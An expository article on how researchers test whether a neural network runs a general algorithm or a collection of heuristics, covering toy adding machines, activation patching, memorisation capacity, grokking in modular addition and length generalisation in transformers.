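# Empirical tests for telling a general algorithm apart from a collection of heuristics in a neural network

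## What is being told apart, and what a test needs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the network's answers fit a body of examples. Nobody specifies how the trained network gets from a question to an answer, and two networks that answer equally well may work in different ways. One may run a single procedure that holds for every input, while the other may combine many narrow rules that happen to cover the inputs tried so far. A general procedure should still work on cases that were not in the training examples, but a collection of rules may fail on them without warning. Some tests for telling the two apart use only the network's answers, while others come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what networks compute internally.

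### Algorithms, heuristics and lookup tables

An algorithm is a procedure that computes the same intermediate quantities by the same steps for every input in its domain. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes such a procedure as a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the values of others. In pencil-and-paper addition, for example, the carry is a variable, and its mechanism is the rule that it equals 1 when the column to its right adds up to 10 or more.

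A heuristic is a simple rule that helps find the answer on some inputs but does not carry out the whole task. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, give the example of catching a ball. A player could in principle solve the differential equations of the ball's flight, but experiments suggest that players use simpler methods. In one, the player looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. This works if the ball is already high in the air.

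A collection of heuristics, or bag of heuristics, consists of many such rules whose outputs a system adds or otherwise combines. A lookup table stores one answer for each input and shares nothing between inputs.

### Three machines that add

The task of adding two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 possible inputs, and three imaginary machines get all of them right.

The lookup table stores 10,000 answers and returns the one that belongs to the input.

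The heuristic machine divides the range of each number into twenty bands of five (0–4, 5–9, ..., 95–99). It has one rule for each of the 400 pairs of bands. If the first number is between 45 and 49 and the second is between 35 and 39, the sum must be between 80 and 88, so the rule for that pair gives one point to each of these nine answers. Another 100 rules deal with last digits. For example, the rule for numbers ending in 7 and 8 gives one point to every answer that ends in 5. For 47 + 38, exactly two rules apply, and 85 is the only answer that gets two points. The method never fails, because nine consecutive numbers cannot contain the same last digit twice.

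The carrying machine adds the way children learn to. It adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carry to get 8. It needs a rule for the carry and a list of the sums of all 100 pairs of digits, which it uses for both columns.

| | Lookup table | Heuristic machine | Carrying machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | 10,000 answers | 400 band rules, 100 last-digit rules | 100 digit sums, one carry rule |
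| Inputs that use one item | 1 | 25 for a band rule, 100 for a last-digit rule | 199 for a digit sum, all 10,000 for the carry rule |
| Result for 123 + 45 | none | last digit 8, the rest open | 168 |

All three machines score 100% on these 10,000 inputs. They compute the same function on those inputs, so any other score based only on their answers would also be the same for all three. Evidence that separates them has to come from new inputs, the machines' internals, or the size of the explanation.

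For 123 + 45, the table has no entry. The heuristic machine has no band for 123, but its last-digit rule still applies and leaves twenty answers tied, all ending in 8. The carrying machine returns 168 if it repeats its column step for as many columns as the input has. A version with exactly two columns would fail, so failure on longer numbers does not prove that no algorithm is at work. If training leaves out some of the 10,000 pairs, correct answers on those pairs rule out the table but not the heuristic machine. The table would lack those entries, but a band rule covers 25 pairs and could form from the ones that remain. Real networks also make mistakes, which these machines do not. Like a new input, a mistake is a case on which rival methods may give different answers.

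The machines differ in which inputs fail when an internal part is changed. Deleting one entry from the table makes one input fail. Deleting a band rule leaves 25 inputs without a unique answer. Fixing the carry at zero makes the carrying machine fail on all 4,500 inputs whose last digits add up to 10 or more. Swapping a value is a more informative test. If the carry from 41 + 32, which is 0, is put into the carrying machine while it works on 47 + 38, the result should change from 85 to 75, whereas the other machines have no carry to swap.

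One explanation has 10,000 entries, another has 500 rules, and the third has a short list of digit sums and a carry rule. These differences in size grow as the numbers being added get longer.

### The parts of a transformer

Looking inside a real network takes some vocabulary. Most of the networks in these studies are transformers, the design behind present language models.

A transformer processes text in units called tokens. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that the methods people use for arithmetic depend on separating a number into digits, but Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta, takes in every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

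For each token the network keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as a code for that token. Layer after layer reads from the stream and adds its results to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. In the prompt "47 + 38 =", heads can copy both numbers to the position of the equals sign, where the answer has to appear. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes one number from the stream, its activation. If neuron *n* has activation aₙ and a fixed output vector vₙ, the MLP adds

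a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

to the stream. At the end the network turns the stream at the last position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token more probable as the next one.

A transformer can easily implement a bag of heuristics because its neurons' contributions add together. A single MLP layer with 500 neurons could hold the whole heuristic machine, with one neuron per rule, each with an output vector that raises the logits of the answers its rule allows. The carrying machine's steps depend on one another, so one might expect it to spread over several layers, with an early layer writing the carry into the residual stream and a later one reading it.

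Activation patching is the basic tool for finding out which parts matter. Nikankin and colleagues run the model on a prompt such as "21 + 17 =" and save its activations. Then they run it on "226 − 68 =", but replace the output of one attention head or one MLP layer with the saved version, and let the rest of the computation continue from there. If the part matters, the probability of the right answer, 158, should fall, or the probability of 38, which belongs to the other prompt, should rise. Their measure averages the two relative changes, with P for probabilities before the patch and P* for those after it:

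E = ½ [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

A large effect shows that a part is important, but not what it computes. To test an algorithm, researchers have to state beforehand which quantity the part holds and what the output should become after the swap, as with the carry above. The swap is the same either way, and Geiger and colleagues note that activation patching is another name for what they call an interchange intervention. Ablation is a cruder method that replaces an activation with zero, an average, or its value on an unrelated input.

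### A range with no sharp borders

The adding machines fit the categories neatly because someone designed them. In trained networks the categories overlap, as a task with units of measurement shows. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, define a heuristic as a simple rule that disagrees with the correct rule on at least one input. Their models have to say which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. "Pick the larger number" is a heuristic, and so is "pick the larger unit". Both comparisons can be expressed as differences of base-10 logarithms. The difference between the numbers is 1.96 in favour of 110 cm, and the difference between the units is 2.00 in favour of 1.2 m, so 1.2 m comes out ahead by 0.04. The sum of the two differences gives the correct answer for every pair, so the two heuristics with equal weights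 make up the exact rule. If the weights are unequal, or if the model records only which side is larger, they become a bag of heuristics that can fail when the quantities are close.

Parallel computation also makes the distinction harder to draw. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post about a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, suggests, as a best guess, that the network works out the board with many independent rules, each for a small area, rather than one algorithm with a short description. A reader replied that a fast parallel circuit for addition would look much the same from inside, with each neuron doing a simple yes-or-no operation and "no algorithm in sight". The reader proposed counting a mass of local rules as an algorithm if a short recipe generates the rules for inputs of every size.

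Even the heuristic machine comes close to meeting that standard, because one recipe produces all 400 band rules: add the lower ends of the two bands and count up eight. But the machine never carries out that recipe. It stores 400 separate results, and any one of them could be wrong without affecting the others.

*Mathematical Informatics* (2026) also makes length the criterion. One can write out any network as a list of matrix operations, which is already a kind of procedure, so without a further condition every network would contain an algorithm. In the strong sense of the word, a network contains an algorithm only if it has a description substantially more compact than the network itself. Compactness is a matter of degree, and Geiger and colleagues likewise treat "computational model" as a notion with clear examples and no sharp boundary.

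Some measurements also point to intermediate cases. Nikankin and colleagues place the bag of heuristics they found in arithmetic between a robust algorithm and memorisation. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited three layers of the open language model OLMo-2 7B, keeping the directions in the MLP weights that many inputs share and removing those that matter to few. The edited model kept 95–106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning, 74–86% on recalling facts without a source text, 66–74% on mathematics and 3–16% on reciting memorised passages. These results rank tasks by how much they depend on narrowly used weights, which is not quite the same as ranking them by method. Arithmetic could have suffered because the model had stored the sums or because exact calculation depends on specialised weights, and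 Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

### When "bag of heuristics" predicts too little

Loosely defined terms are acceptable in general discussion but cause problems when a hypothesis depends on them. The LessWrong post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* proposed the "heuristics hypothesis", that a network can usefully be modeled as many local, interpretable, simple functions whose outputs feed later layers. A commenter objected that this definition makes the claim almost trivial, because it is easy to break a network's computation into simple functions, whether or not anyone could understand the result. For example, each logic gate in a computer is easy to understand, but the whole computer is not.

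According to this objection, the hypothesis predicts nothing unless it limits what counts as a heuristic and how heuristics combine. The reader gave three examples of possible limits. Each heuristic might depend on fewer than five others below it and influence fewer than five above, its inputs and outputs might carry at most 30 bits, or the model might have fewer than 50 layers of heuristics. The post's author agreed that such limits would make the hypothesis stronger but preferred to gather more evidence before setting any. The author also concedes in the post that, given an "infinite bag size", basically anything decomposes into heuristics.

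The objection seems right, and the adding machines support it. The lookup table counts as a bag of 10,000 heuristics if a rule can apply to a single input, and the carrying machine also counts as a bag if rules can feed other rules. "Bag of heuristics" has a definite meaning for the heuristic machine only because its description limits it to 500 rules that each apply to 25 or 100 inputs and combine only by adding points.

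### What to fix before the test

A test therefore needs rival hypotheses that are about as specific as that, and it needs them before anyone runs it. It also needs a task distribution, meaning the set of inputs and how often each comes up, and a score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts these requirements into a general form. An explanation, on this view, is a simpler model that should answer questions about the network, such as what it outputs on a given input, or after a given internal change. The researcher declares which explanations are admissible, how often each question comes up (a distribution μ), and how to measure the error of an answer (D). The error of an explanation *e* is

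L(e) = the average, over questions q from μ, of D(the network's answer to q, the answer to q according to e)

If two admissible explanations tie for the lowest error, the test cannot distinguish them, however much data it uses. The adding machines tie in this way when the only questions are sums of numbers up to 99, because each machine would then explain any of the others with zero error. Removing questions cannot break the tie and may add more explanations to it. Sasaki and colleagues accept a similar limit on their own result, which they present as a simpler account of the models' choices, not as the one mechanism behind them.

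Researchers using this scheme can still choose rivals, questions and a score that make their favourite win, but they have to report the choice. If the only rivals are the table and the carrying machine, success on pairs missing from training looks like proof of carrying, even though the heuristic machine would succeed too. The list of rivals should also include a network that has learned nothing, because an analysis can appear to find something even there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that a simple classifier could recover some information about the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, a language model, when its weights were random. The title refers to a dead salmon that researchers put in a brain scanner in 2009 and showed photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs.

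The choice of inputs matters just as much. Fixing the carry at zero changes nothing on the 5,500 additions whose last digits sum to 9 or less, so testing only those would make the carry look useless. The result also depends on how answers are scored. On 123 + 45, counting only fully correct answers gives the table and the heuristic machine the same score unless the heuristic machine guesses correctly among the twenty tied answers, while counting correct digits gives it credit for the final 8.

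## Small finite tasks, where a lookup table and an algorithm behave alike

The three adding machines gave identical answers on every input in their range, and the same problem arises in any task with few enough inputs to list. Testing every input shows whether a network is right but not how it works, because a lookup table can compute any function on a finite set of inputs.

### A conversation from a stored list

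The best-known version of this problem comes from philosophy. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even if a machine passed every time, this would not prove it was intelligent.

Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party's replies all make sense. English has a finite number of words, so the list is finite. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on. The machine could hold a sensible conversation about anything for an hour, yet Block says it "has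 the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers did all the thinking beforehand. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

One objection is that nobody could store such a list. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and that an hour-long conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. That answer is fair for a philosophical definition, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how an actual machine works.

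Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, calculated how long a conversation can get before a lookup table for it would no longer fit in the universe. Physics suggests that the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits, which Shieber rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of possible conversations, so even that much storage runs out after about 670 bits. At about one bit per letter of English, that is roughly 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. A machine that can respond sensibly to most conversations longer than that must be using something other than a lookup table.

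### How large a table fits in a network

The same calculation works for arithmetic in a neural network. There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. Their sums run from 0 to 1,998, so each takes 11 bits to store, and a lookup table of all the sums takes 11 million bits.

Two studies have measured how much a network can store per parameter (adjustable number). Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on invented biographies with randomly chosen birth dates, universities and other facts. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. They calculated how many fewer bits were needed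 to write down the strings with the help of the trained model. As they added more strings, this saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

| Digits per number | Pairs | Bits per sum | Bits for the table | Parameters at 2 bits each | Parameters at 3.6 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 2 | 10,000 | 8 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 22,000 |
| up to 3 | 1 million | 11 | 11 million | 5.5 million | 3.1 million |
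| up to 4 | 100 million | 15 | 1.5 billion | 750 million | 420 million |
| up to 5 | 10 billion | 18 | 180 billion | 90 billion | 50 billion |
| up to 6 | 1 trillion | 21 | 21 trillion | 10.5 trillion | 5.8 trillion |
| up to 20 | 10⁴⁰ | 68 | 6.8 × 10⁴¹ | 3.4 × 10⁴¹ | 1.9 × 10⁴¹ |

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store all the three-digit sums in less than 0.1% of its capacity, and all the four-digit sums in about a tenth of it. The real limit may be how often each sum appears in training, since ordinary text contains 2 + 2 far more often than 637 + 284. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that when seven out of eight training tokens were junk, the capacity for facts that came up 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Even after that reduction, the 8-billion-parameter model would have 400 million bits, enough to store the three-digit table 36 times. Correct three-digit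 sums from a large language model are therefore weak evidence of an algorithm.

With 20-digit numbers, however, a model with a trillion parameters could store only about 50 billion of the 10⁴⁰ answers, so the chance that it has stored the answer to a randomly chosen question is about 5 in 10³⁰. A few correct answers to random questions are therefore enough to rule out a table of whole sums.

### Rules that fit where the table does not

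Ruling out a lookup table still leaves other possible methods. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque imagines a person who cannot add but has a book that gives the sum of every possible list of twenty ten-digit numbers. The book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it cannot exist. Levesque argues that anyone who gets these sums right without it has to take the numbers apart, look up small sums and combine the results. Levesque would call such a procedure addition, however odd its steps, if it works for any list of numbers or can easily be extended to do so.

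The condition that a method works for any list is hard to check in a network. Testers see only a sample of the network's answers, usually with some errors, and a collection of heuristics can produce the same sample. Suppose a network works out each digit of a 20-digit sum from only six digits: the two in that column and the four in the next two columns to the right. It could store one rule for each combination of six digits at each position, about 18 million rules in total, which would fit into about 36 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter.

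These rules fail when a carry must pass through two or more neighbouring columns that each add up to 9. For 555 + 445 they would give 000 instead of 1000, because the rule for the leading digit does not use the digits in the last column, where the carry starts. The rules would still get about 92% of random 20-digit sums completely right. Including one more column would raise this to 99% but require about 100 times as much storage.

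Block mentions a similar mixture for conversation. A machine that only had to do as well as most people might combine a few stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father".

### A network that adds on a circle

The most closely studied small finite task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Modulo 113, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. The possible inputs are the 12,769 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112.

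Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible input pairs and tested it on the rest. A lookup table covering every pair would take about 89,000 bits, and the network had about 226,000 parameters, so it had room for one. After training, it got nearly all the held-out pairs right, and its weights contained a method based on trigonometry.

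The method uses angles of the form *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* is called the frequency. Going up by 113 turns the angle through *k* full circles, so the wrapping around happens automatically. For inputs *a* and *b* the steps are:

1. The embedding, which turns each token into a list of numbers, represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on a circle. It does the same for *b*.
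2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these values and combine the products, which gives the point for the sum:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*),
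   which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.
4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies, and the total is the logit of *c*.

A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. At *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. At *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them. The heuristic machine's rules similarly leave several answers possible until their points are added together. But the circle method counts as an algorithm because each frequency contributes to every input by the same steps, while a band rule applies to only 25 inputs.

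Several measurements supported this account. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP, 433 closely followed formulas that each used only one of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues replaced these neurons' activations with the values from the formulas, the network's accuracy did not change.

### Removing the key frequencies

Nanda and colleagues also ablated the frequencies. They wrote the network's logits for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves, deleted some of the waves, and measured the effect on the loss, an error score that is 0 for perfect predictions and about 4.7 for an even guess among 113 answers.

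Deleting any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while deleting all the others lowered it by 70%, apparently because they had contributed only noise. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, each used three or four key frequencies. Deleting all of these raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than guessing.

The network's failure when a few frequencies are deleted is good evidence against a lookup table. Nanda and colleagues expected memorised answers to be spread over all frequencies, so that deleting a few would do little harm. The ablations are weaker evidence about the steps between input and output, because any method that used the same frequencies would fail without them.

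### The delayed jump in accuracy

The network did not use this method at first. After about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, it had memorised them, but its accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low until around 10,000 epochs, when it rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

To see what happened in between, Nanda and colleagues deleted the final network's key frequencies at different points in training and measured the loss on the training pairs. During the first 1,400 epochs the network did not use these frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, deleting them raised the loss more and more, so the network was coming to rely on the circle method even for pairs it had memorised. Its loss on held-out pairs barely changed over this period. Performance on held-out pairs jumped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay, which pushes weights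 towards zero during training, removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality*, which extended the analysis to group multiplication in 2023, describes these answers as noise that had held back the general algorithm.

At epoch 9,000, the network already contained the algorithm, mixed with the memorised answers. It scored perfectly on the training pairs but poorly on the rest, so someone who tested it then might have concluded that it was a lookup table. A poor held-out score shows that a network does not generalise well yet, but the network may still contain a general algorithm.

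Model size can also rule out a full lookup table. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small two-layer transformers on half of the pairs in modular division. These networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so for modulus 113, memorising the training half would take about 55,000 parameters and a full table about 110,000. The smallest networks that got nearly everything right, including held-out pairs, had slightly fewer than 55,000 parameters, too few to store a full table.

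Larger networks had room to memorise the training pairs, but many still generalised without delay. Consistent grokking began at roughly the size where networks could memorise random answers faster than they could learn to divide. Whether a network memorises first seems to depend on which solution training reaches sooner, so spare capacity alone is poor evidence that a network uses a lookup table.

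### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also differ in which algorithm they learn. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that, with the same training set, small changes in a network's settings or starting weights could change the method it learned for modular addition. Some networks learned several methods in parallel.

The "clock" is the method above, which multiplies coordinates to add two angles. The "pizza" starts by averaging the two points on the circle. The coordinates of their midpoint are

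cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2) and cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2).

The midpoint therefore lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite. These two directions differ by half a turn, so doubling the angle gives the right result in both cases. The first factor, however, depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. If their points are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and that frequency gives only a weak signal, so the network has to rely on other frequencies.

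The logits can distinguish a pizza network from a clock network, because the strength of each frequency's contribution varies with the difference between *a* and *b* in a pizza network but stays the same in a clock network. Accuracy and the frequency ablations cannot separate them, since both networks can get every pair right and both fail without their frequencies.

Whether these count as two algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm behind networks that look different in detail. It cites earlier findings that simple one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers (about 56 for addition modulo 113), while one-layer transformers used far fewer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how such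 frequencies arise in two-layer networks without attention by a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which features with favorable random initial weights come to dominate during training.

### What held-out pairs leave open

On a finite task, held-out pairs mainly test for memorisation. A table that contained only the training pairs would have to guess on the others and get about 1 in 113 right. A table that ignored the order of the two numbers would score about 30% if a random 30% of the pairs were in training, because the reverse of a held-out pair would have a 30% chance of being among them. Putting *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* on the same side of the split removes this advantage. The near-perfect score in Nanda and colleagues' experiment is far above both figures.

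Random held-out pairs are much less effective at detecting heuristics such as the heuristic machine's band rules. If training includes a random 30% of all pairs, the chance that it misses all 25 pairs that a given band rule covers is about 1 in 7,500.

A harder split would hold out whole blocks, such as every pair whose first number is 45 to 49 and second is 35 to 39. The band rule for that block would have no training examples, while the carrying algorithm would still add correctly. But the tester has to guess the form of the rules beforehand, and a block that makes one set of heuristics fail may not affect another.

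Nanda and colleagues' network has number tokens only for 0 to 112, so nobody can test whether its method works on larger numbers. The evidence that it runs an algorithm comes mainly from its weights, activations and ablations, and its score on held-out inputs adds support.

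## Testing on longer and unfamiliar inputs

Inputs to modular addition have a fixed length, but inputs to ordinary addition, copying and sorting can vary in length, so researchers can train a network on inputs up to length *n* and test it on longer ones. A machine that adds by carrying needs no new rules for an eleventh column, while rules fitted to ten columns may not apply there. High accuracy beyond *n*, called length generalisation, counts as evidence for an algorithm, and a sharp drop in accuracy counts as evidence for heuristics or stored answers. Both inferences need controls, because longer inputs usually differ from the training inputs in other ways too.

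### Building the experiment

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained transformers to count. Given two numbers, such as 2 and 5, the network has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then stop. Networks trained on answers of 1 to 50 tokens counted almost perfectly at 100 tokens, and those trained with a maximum of 60 or more did so up to 150, the longest length tested. Networks trained on answers of only one length did not generalise at all. The start and end numbers ranged from 0 to 155 during training, so the longer tests contained no unfamiliar numbers.

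Unfamiliar positions are harder to avoid. A transformer usually gets the order of its tokens from a position encoding. In the simplest scheme, it learns one vector for each position and adds it to the vector for the token there. If no training example reaches position 51, training never adjusts that position's vector. One remedy is to start each training example at a random point in a longer window. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) instead gives each example random positions, in increasing order, from the whole test range, so three tokens might get positions 4, 61 and 120. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) draws continuous position values for the same reason. Some experiments leave out position encodings, since a transformer in which each token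 attends only to earlier ones can still pick up some information about order.

The format of the task also matters. Addition is easier if the network writes the last digit first, because each new digit then depends only on one pair of digits and the previous carry. Index hints put a letter before each digit so that the network can match digits by their letters. For example, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1.

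The result is a curve of accuracy against length, usually with the training limit marked. Most studies count an answer as correct only if every token is right, so accuracy falls with length even if the error rate per token stays the same. A network that gets each digit right 99.9% of the time would get about 96% of 40-digit answers and 90% of 100-digit answers right. A slow decline is therefore consistent with the network using the same method at every length, but a sudden drop just past the training limit needs another explanation.

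The random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data, can also change the curve. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues plot 20 runs and their median, which shows what training typically finds. Some other studies report only the best of 10 or 20 runs, which shows that training can find a solution but not whether it typically does.

### Why some tasks extrapolate

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues explain differences between tasks with RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of transformer layers. Their version, RASP-L, has no loops. Its programs can compare positions or move one step from a position, but cannot do other arithmetic with them. According to their RASP-L conjecture, a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

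1. A single transformer could do the task at every length.
2. The solution is a simple RASP-L program.
3. The training data are diverse enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but fails elsewhere.

A network's ability to copy strings longer than those it trained on can depend on whether tokens repeat. When none repeat, as in *a c d b*, the network can write *d*, then find *d* in the input and output the token that follows it. One attention step marks each position with the token before it, and a second finds the position marked *d* and copies its token, *b*. The same steps work at any length. Networks trained on strings of up to 40 tokens without repeats copied such strings of 50 tokens perfectly.

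In *a b a a b*, however, *a* is followed once by *a* and twice by *b*, so the last letter written does not determine the next one. Matching the last five letters would help with some strings, but any string of more than 36 letters from a two-letter alphabet repeats at least one five-letter sequence. A general solution has to track its position in the string, for example by reading the 37th input letter when it writes the 37th output letter. RASP-L does not allow the position arithmetic needed for this, and the networks failed on longer strings.

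In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised form of training. They used a related language, C-RASP, whose programs count the positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. To check whether a string contains *ab*, a program marks every *b* that comes right after an *a*, counts the marks and accepts the string if there is at least one.

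For each *n*, the idealised training picks a transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length *n*/2 and is about as simple as possible. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for all large enough *n*, every such transformer is also correct up to length *n*. This is because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some length. Once *n*/2 has passed all those lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

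The framework can also prove that a task lies outside this class. Suppose Alice sees a string of N letters, and Bob has to work out what the network computes while it writes the copy. For transformers the theorem covers, Alice only needs to send Bob C log N bits, where C does not depend on N. But even with a two-letter alphabet there are 2ᴺ possible strings, so Bob needs N bits to tell them apart. N exceeds C log N for long enough strings, so no such transformer can copy them all. Huang, Yang and colleagues use the same bound to rule out addition of *n*-digit numbers.

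They tested the theory on 17 simple formal languages, training networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages, and the networks generalised on all of these. They proved that the other four have no C-RASP program, and the networks failed on them. One of these four consists of strings of *a*s, *b*s and *e*s in which the last letter other than *e* must be *b*. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses the theory to explain why transformers keep making occasional errors on a related memory task called flip-flop.

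*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a task with a short RASP program may still be hard to learn, because large networks with random starting weights mix many computations. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues do not claim that the trained weights contain the program. Still, *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the most predictive account so far.

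Newer work studies how long the training inputs have to be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) answers this for one family of two-layer C-RASP programs. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* reports that no method can compute the required length for every C-RASP program. With finite precision there is a bound, but it is exponential. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that two fixed-precision transformers that agree on every input up to a certain length agree on all inputs. In principle, testing every input up to that length would therefore be conclusive, but a sample of inputs up to length 150 falls far short of that.

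### Shortcuts to automata

An automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that updates its state after each symbol it reads. The parity automaton, for example, switches between the states "even" and "odd" whenever it reads a 1. Processing 100 symbols one at a time takes 100 steps, but transformers with far fewer than 100 layers can learn to predict the automaton's states.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can simulate any automaton with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. It can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, so that two "switch" instructions become "no change", for instance, and then combine the results in pairs until one remains. This takes seven rounds for 100 symbols and eight for 200, so a network with only enough layers for seven rounds would fail on the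 longer input even though its method was sound.

"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" reports results for transformers of up to 16 layers, trained on sequences of 100 symbols from 19 automata. For every finite automaton tested, the best of 20 runs reached over 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same length. There were far too many possible sequences for the networks to have memorised them.

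Parity has an even shorter solution. One attention layer can count the 1s, and an MLP can then decide whether the count is even. An ordinary MLP has to learn the answer for each count separately, so this method combines a counting algorithm with a lookup table. Fewer than 1 in 50,000 random sequences of 100 bits contain more than 70 ones, so the table's entries for higher counts have almost no training examples.

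The experiments fit this account. The standard transformers' accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s in the input, and it dropped sharply on longer sequences. An LSTM, a network that applies the same update after every symbol, kept perfect accuracy in both tests. Transformers that output each intermediate state and had a built-in bias toward recent tokens did too.

Later designs let a transformer repeat steps too. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) applies the same layers more times to longer inputs, which improved generalisation on copying, parity and addition. Ordinary transformers still struggle to extrapolate on binary sums without index hints, according to *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), which trains on sums of fewer than 20 digits and tests on 20 to 60.

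### How much depends on format and seed

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) report the best-known success with decimal addition in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*. They combined reversed digits, index hints and randomised positions with FIRE, a position encoding that learns how attention should depend on the distance between tokens. After training on numbers of up to 40 digits, the best model from ten runs added 100-digit numbers with over 98% accuracy. With other position encodings, accuracy declined visibly beyond 60 digits, and without index hints no encoding worked on numbers longer than those in training.

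The range depended strongly on the training limit:

| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers added well | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 1.0 |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 1.25 |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 1.5 |
| 40 digits | 100 digits, the longest tested | 2.5 |

The same recipe therefore looks like a failure at a limit of 10 and like an algorithm at a limit of 40.

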